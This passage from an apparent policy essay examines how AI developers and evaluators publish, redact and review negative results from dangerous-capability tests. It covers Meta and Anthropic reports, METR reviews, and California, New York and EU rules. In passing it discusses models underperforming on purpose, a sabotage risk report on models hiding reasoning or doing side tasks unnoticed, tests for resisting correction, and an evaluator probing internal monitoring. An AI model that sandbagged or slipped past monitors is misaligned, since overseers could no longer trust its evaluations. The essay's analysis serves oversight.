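A developer can avoid this by writing its rules before the test and following them whatever the score. It might decide never to publish results for separate steps, or to delay every detailed report by three months. *STREAM* already encourages developers to register with a credible third party what their results would mean, and they could register their redaction rules at the same time. But such rules will sometimes hide details that turn out to be harmless.

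The rules also need an exception for unexpected weaknesses, since nobody can list them all in advance. Every report could say that the developer withholds any weakness it has not yet fixed, even if it has found none. A reviewer could check that the developer used the exception only for real weaknesses.

The rules should also cover how the report marks each cut. In one of the standard's examples, a redacted answer shows how many steps the evaluators removed and roughly how many words they contained. For a croissant recipe, "four steps, about 600 words" would help a critic see that the question required a detailed answer, but it would also show a hostile reader how complicated that part of the task was. The developer could describe the difficulty broadly instead.

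### Why evaluators keep test questions private

Evaluators have a separate reason to keep their questions private, even when the subject is harmless. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text. If that text includes the questions and answers, which researchers call contamination, a model may memorize them, and its score will partly measure memory instead of skill.

Suppose a model can answer 40% of 200 baking questions without having memorised the answers. If it has memorised the answers to 100 of them, it will get those right and 40 of the others, for a score of 70%. It would reach the developer's threshold without being any better at baking. The Frontier Model Forum warns that published solutions may explain some of models' success on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles that evaluators often use in cyber tests.

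Contamination raises scores, so it does not usually cause a false negative. If a model has seen the answers and still fails, that is even stronger evidence that it lacks the skill. But if a later model does well, evaluators cannot tell whether it has gained a dangerous skill or seen the answers, and a developer might wrongly dismiss a real warning as contamination. Published questions could also make a test easier for a model to recognise, which would matter if the model then underperformed on purpose.

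Both sets of guidelines ask evaluators to publish one example question, with any dangerous details removed. If a model memorises the answer, its score can rise by at most half a percentage point on a 200-question test and about three points on a 33-question test, such as the private one in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving the published question out of the score, as long as that question is typical of the rest.

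Keeping questions private makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, a model that knows the subject perfectly will score only 90%, and a model near the threshold could appear to be safely below it. An independent reviewer can check for such mistakes without making the questions public. If 20 of 200 answers were wrong, a reviewer who checked 20 at random would have about an 89% chance of choosing at least one wrong answer.

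## What developers publish and what the law lets them redact

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers and *STREAM* are voluntary, and developers have reported negative results in very different ways. In early 2025, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* found that Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only tests with the safeguards on. Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and 3.5 covered only "low-refusal" versions, a term Anthropic did not clearly define, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of its R1 model. Readers of the Gemini report could not tell whether the model lacked a dangerous skill or had it but refused to use it. Two reports from 2026, by Meta and Anthropic, make that distinction easier to draw in different ways.

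### Meta's scores

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* covers an open-weight model for writing code. It gives scores with margins of error and, for most tests, the number of questions. These are some of the results:

| Test | Size | Meta's model | Three other open-weight models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 101 questions | 23.8% | 25.7% to 40.7% | 22.0% |
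| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 200 questions | 32.7% | 38.5% to 47.4% | 33.0% |
| Meta's private test on laboratory protocols | 400 questions | 43.6% | 46.0% to 51.0% | – |
| Public hacking challenges | 40 challenges | 25.0% | 17.5% to 27.5% | – |
| Practice machines to break into | 10 machines | 0 | 0 | – |

Meta concludes that the model poses no frontier risks beyond those that already exist. Meta published the scores, so readers can check this conclusion, and it mostly holds. The clearest exception is a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where Meta's model scored 17.7% and Qwen3-Coder, a comparison model, scored 12.5%, with margins of error that do not overlap. But gpt-oss-120b, another comparison model, scored 25.0%, so anyone who wanted that skill could already use a better model for it.

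The scores also make the verdict of "no worse than existing models" less reassuring. On both troubleshooting tests, Meta's model did about as well as human experts, and all three comparison models did better. Readers would not know this if a developer published only the verdict.

Meta describes its elicitation in some detail. It tried a range of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and reported the best result for each area. It allowed up to 65,536 tokens of output. In the cyber tests, each model had ten 15-minute attempts at every task, and Meta found that longer attempts brought almost no further successes. The Forum's tiers would keep most of these details private. An attacker probably gains little from them in this case, since he can download the model and try his own prompts.

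The ten practice machines come from Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking. None of the four models broke into any of them, even though Meta told the models what kinds of flaw were present and supplied the answer to any step they failed. Failing with this help is stronger evidence of inability than failing without it. However, ten attempts at the same machine are not independent, so it is safest to count ten trials, one per machine, rather than a hundred. With ten failures, the 95% upper bound on a model's success rate is 26%, which means it might still break into about a quarter of similar machines.

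Meta also reports that the models completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps, on average. Partial results like these could help someone decide which steps to do without a model. In this case they probably reveal little, because anyone can download all four models and repeat the exercise.

The most serious weakness, which Meta itself states, is that it did not retrain the model to remove its safety training or sharpen harmful skills. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. In some of the cyber tests, a model gave general advice instead of attempting the task. Meta thinks safety training may have caused this, so some of the failures may have been refusals. Skilled groups can retrain an open-weight model, so the negative result is good evidence only about users who cannot.

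Meta tested whether the model tended to resist correction or seek power and found nothing concerning, but it left out the results because it thought the research was too immature to interpret. That reason is respectable and unrelated to trade secrets or public safety, but the omission leaves readers with Meta's conclusion and almost no information about the tests.

### Anthropic's verdicts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with conclusions instead of scores. Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making novel ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

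"Treats as having" describes a decision to apply safeguards. Like "we cannot rule it out", it does not mean that the tests found the capability. Anthropic uses the same phrase for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The summary supports the CB-2 verdict by comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and did not improve on several of its weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic adds that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce human expertise. A hostile reader learns from this that he would still need experts, but neither he nor a regulator who reads only the summary learns at which step.

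Comparisons of this kind are common in Anthropic's cards. In July 2026, Anthropic described the AI research skills of Claude Opus 5 as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, and based its assessment of alignment risk partly on the finding that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. How reassuring such a comparison is depends on how safe the other model is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 as well. But Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

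A model can fall short of CB-2 and still greatly help a capable group. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's policy used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The later wording describes a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording makes it easier to report that a model has not crossed the threshold, because replacing a team's best people is a much higher bar than helping the team. A model below CB-2 could still give state programmes the kind of help that Anthropic could not rule out for Claude Opus 4.6.

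Anyone comparing negative results across cards therefore has to check whether the threshold stayed the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes to Anthropic's policy, which makes this check easier.

Outsiders have tried to assess the evidence behind these verdicts. MCNAIR reviewed what Anthropic had published about CB-2 and Mythos 5.1, and pointed out that Anthropic depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for the threshold dated from May 2026. Experts' judgements may well be better evidence for a threshold about replacing experts, but they are hard for others to repeat. This makes it more important that Anthropic fully describes who the experts were and what they saw.

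Anthropic has been quite open about a safeguard that failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company searched those chats for misuse. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62 others. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably Claude Sonnet 5 detects misuse.

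### What outside evaluators publish and keep back

Anthropic writes in the Opus 5.5 card that external testing was consistent with its finding that the model remains far from replacing the company's AI researchers. METR, which ran some of that testing, reports that it had access to the model for ten business days, used five tasks, and did not intend the work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026). Both statements can be true, since a short test can agree with a conclusion without being able to confirm it. But a reader who saw only Anthropic's sentence might give the outside test more weight than METR does.

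METR also discloses who controlled the text. It wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. There was no payment. A note like this does not weaken security, and it helps readers judge a negative result because they can allow for the possibility that a developer softened an awkward passage.

Evaluators can also describe what they left out. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, writing for METR in an online discussion, listed three kinds of material that it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions or the tone. Honest readers can learn from such a list what type of evidence they lack, while an adversary learns little, because none of the three categories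 points to a particular skill.

A larger METR pilot, which produced the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had looser rules. Before publication, METR let participating companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It marked a redaction only if it considered the passage highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. A company could also withdraw at any time before approving its information, and nobody outside would know. METR regards this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for a company's approval, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

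A company's unannounced withdrawal would matter more than unmarked redactions, because METR saw the material that companies removed and judged that it did not change the conclusions. If a company with bad results withdraws, the published findings describe only the companies that stayed, and readers cannot correct for the omission. Publishing the number of companies that started would solve most of this problem without identifying the one that left.

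Government institutes have sometimes hidden the names of models instead of the results. In May 2024, the British AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) reported tests of five models, identifying them only by colour names. Readers learned that some models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training, but not which models these were. Withholding the names stops an adversary from using the results to choose between models. However, a negative result then cannot reassure anyone about a particular product, and a developer whose model did well on safety gets no credit.

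Evaluators face a harder choice about what to publish when they find weaknesses in a developer's defences, because an attacker can use the finding until someone fixes it. METR's *Updates* records that a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several novel vulnerabilities. The entry describes none of the methods, but it still shows that the defences were imperfect, and it gives a rough measure of how imperfect by reporting what one specialist found in three weeks.

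Evaluators who hold confidential details become targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Any scheme that gives reviewers details withheld from a public report, including attestation, depends on those reviewers' security.

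### When a reviewer sees the unredacted report

Anthropic has let outsiders judge its redactions as well as its conclusions, first with a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model takes harmful actions of its own accord. Anthropic showed the full text to METR and to an internal team that stress-tests its safety claims, and asked both to comment on the redactions. METR could compare redacted and unredacted drafts, and it obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.

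Anthropic repeated the exercise in early 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. It said it could remove text if publication would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would give away commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public to make up for it. Only the second ground requires the company to weigh its own interest against the public's.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the cuts by four criteria:

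- their general nature and scope
- whether the reasons that Anthropic gave in public were right
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and transparency
- whether any of them bore on METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and the other as made for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It would have labelled the safety redaction "public safety and operational security". METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, but that part of one passage could have been published with little disadvantage. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

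This is a fairly favorable result, and the corrections to the labels are useful because nobody else could have made them. But the review also shows that redactions may have little to do with the quality of a safety argument. Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4.6 could not carry out complex plans or hide its reasoning well enough to do serious damage unnoticed. METR objected that the report gave very limited evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch a worrying new ability. The report contained few predictions that a test could have proved wrong, and its evidence about hidden reasoning did not come from strong elicitation, such as further training.

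None of that was redacted. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR's review includes two facts that were not in the report. Anthropic disclosed them in private correspondence, where it answered more than two dozen questions. The first is that Anthropic's experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without being noticed had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. The second is that an automated check of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included what it shared only in correspondence, so its favourable judgement of the five redactions does not cover these omissions.

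The first of them bears directly on negative results. A published score that overstates a dangerous skill may draw unwarranted attention to the model, and correcting it would be a mild deterrent. METR also said that finding the error made the evaluators slightly less worried about this skill and slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

Outside review can lead a developer to change its report. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The second version accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. An appendix to each explained how the two versions differed, so readers could see what the criticism had achieved. METR's *Updates* also lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. That report also contains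 an assessment by Claude, which is hardly an independent reviewer because Anthropic developed it.

The table of contents in Anthropic's February report includes the line "[Appendix redacted]". It appears between an entry on the company's protection levels and one on the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A reader might guess that the missing appendix also deals with security. That guess could easily be wrong, but moving all redacted appendices to the end would have prevented it.

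Labels that give the reason for each redaction create a similar problem on a larger scale. In the Opus 4.6 report, they let a hostile reader ignore the four commercial passages and concentrate on the one about public safety. METR's more precise label would narrow the subject further. But the labels are also the only way for critics to see whether a company is using safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy. As a compromise, the company could publish the number of redactions made for each reason and let a reviewer check which reason applies to each passage.

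### Redaction under California and New York law

California was the first American state to write rules for these redactions. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. When a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

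SB 53 allows redactions needed to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and must keep the redacted information for five years. It does not routinely have to send the unredacted version to a regulator.

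New York took a different approach in the first version of its RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Its redaction rules covered a developer's safety plan, which the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could see on request with only the cuts that federal law required. It also required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, but did not require them to publish that record. This would have been valuable for negative results, because an official who doubted a claim that a model could not do something could have looked for a record of how the developer tested it.

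Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments replaced much of the original text with language modelled on California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Redaction under the EU's code of practice

The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Officials who receive that information must protect trade secrets. The act does not itself require a public report on dangerous capabilities. The developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

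A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter give the AI Office a full model report, redacted only where national security law requires it. They also publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. They may remove from the summary anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Meta declined to sign the code.

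| Rule | Grounds for a cut | Public explanation of the cut | Who can see the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Required, as far as the reason for the cut allows | No regulator automatically; the developer keeps it for five years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, information that other laws protect | Not required | The attorney general and homeland security officials, on request |
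| EU code of practice | The effectiveness of safeguards and security, sensitive commercial information | Not required | The AI Office |

California's rule is better for members of the public who want to know why a passage is missing, while the European rule is better for officials who want to read the passage. A developer that operates in both places may have to explain its redactions to the public and let officials read the redacted text. An official in Brussels could then check whether the explanation in a Californian report was honest, although neither rule sets up such a check.

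### Negative results and trade secrets

California's law requires developers to summarise the results of their assessments, and it allows redactions on the same grounds whether or not a test found a danger. It has no special provision for the fuller disclosure that some experts want from developers who say their models lack a dangerous capability, or for the Forum's idea of saying less once a model has crossed a threshold. A developer could still say less about dangerous models by citing public safety more often in its reports on them.

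Another part of SB 53 may matter more for negative results. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and they are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer might claim in good faith that a model "cannot" do something after 30 attempts with a small token budget, but whether the claim was reasonable would depend on the number of attempts, the tools and the detection rate, which a brief summary omits. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer the more accurate "our tests did not show this capability".

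The European code does make publication depend partly on the result. A developer does not have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Roughly, this means that the reference model has already been through a full risk assessment with acceptable results, and that the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks. The exemption saves work on minor releases, but it applies when the case for a model's safety depends mostly on a comparison with another model, whose own result may have been only narrowly acceptable. The AI Office can check the comparison, but independent researchers cannot unless the developer publishes it anyway.

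The exemption also means that a missing summary can be a sign that a model is no more capable than an older one. If developers used the exemption consistently, an adversary could rely on that sign and not bother trying the model. In practice the adversary could not be sure, because the developer might have decided for some other reason that publication was unnecessary.

All three rules list trade secrets or commercial sensitivity separately from safety, but none sets a stricter test for either. In California both kinds of redaction have to be "necessary". Anthropic's stated policy for the Opus 4.6 report was somewhat stricter for commercial redactions, which had to be worth the loss to the public. A regulator could reasonably adopt that distinction, because the public benefits when a developer withholds a dangerous question and its answer, while only the developer benefits when it withholds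 the number of attempts out of embarrassment.

The biggest gap is that a duty to explain redactions covers only what a developer removes from a document. SB 53 calls for summaries, which always leave things out. Suppose a developer has a 200-page internal account of its croissant tests and publishes two pages saying that the model failed. It has no redactions to describe or justify, even if the full account shows that it never checked whether the test could detect the skill. If it had published the full account with one paragraph blacked out, it would have had to explain the redaction. California could remove this incentive to write less by listing a few facts that every summary must contain, such as the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and the detection rate. A developer that wanted to withhold one of them would then have to say so and give its reason.
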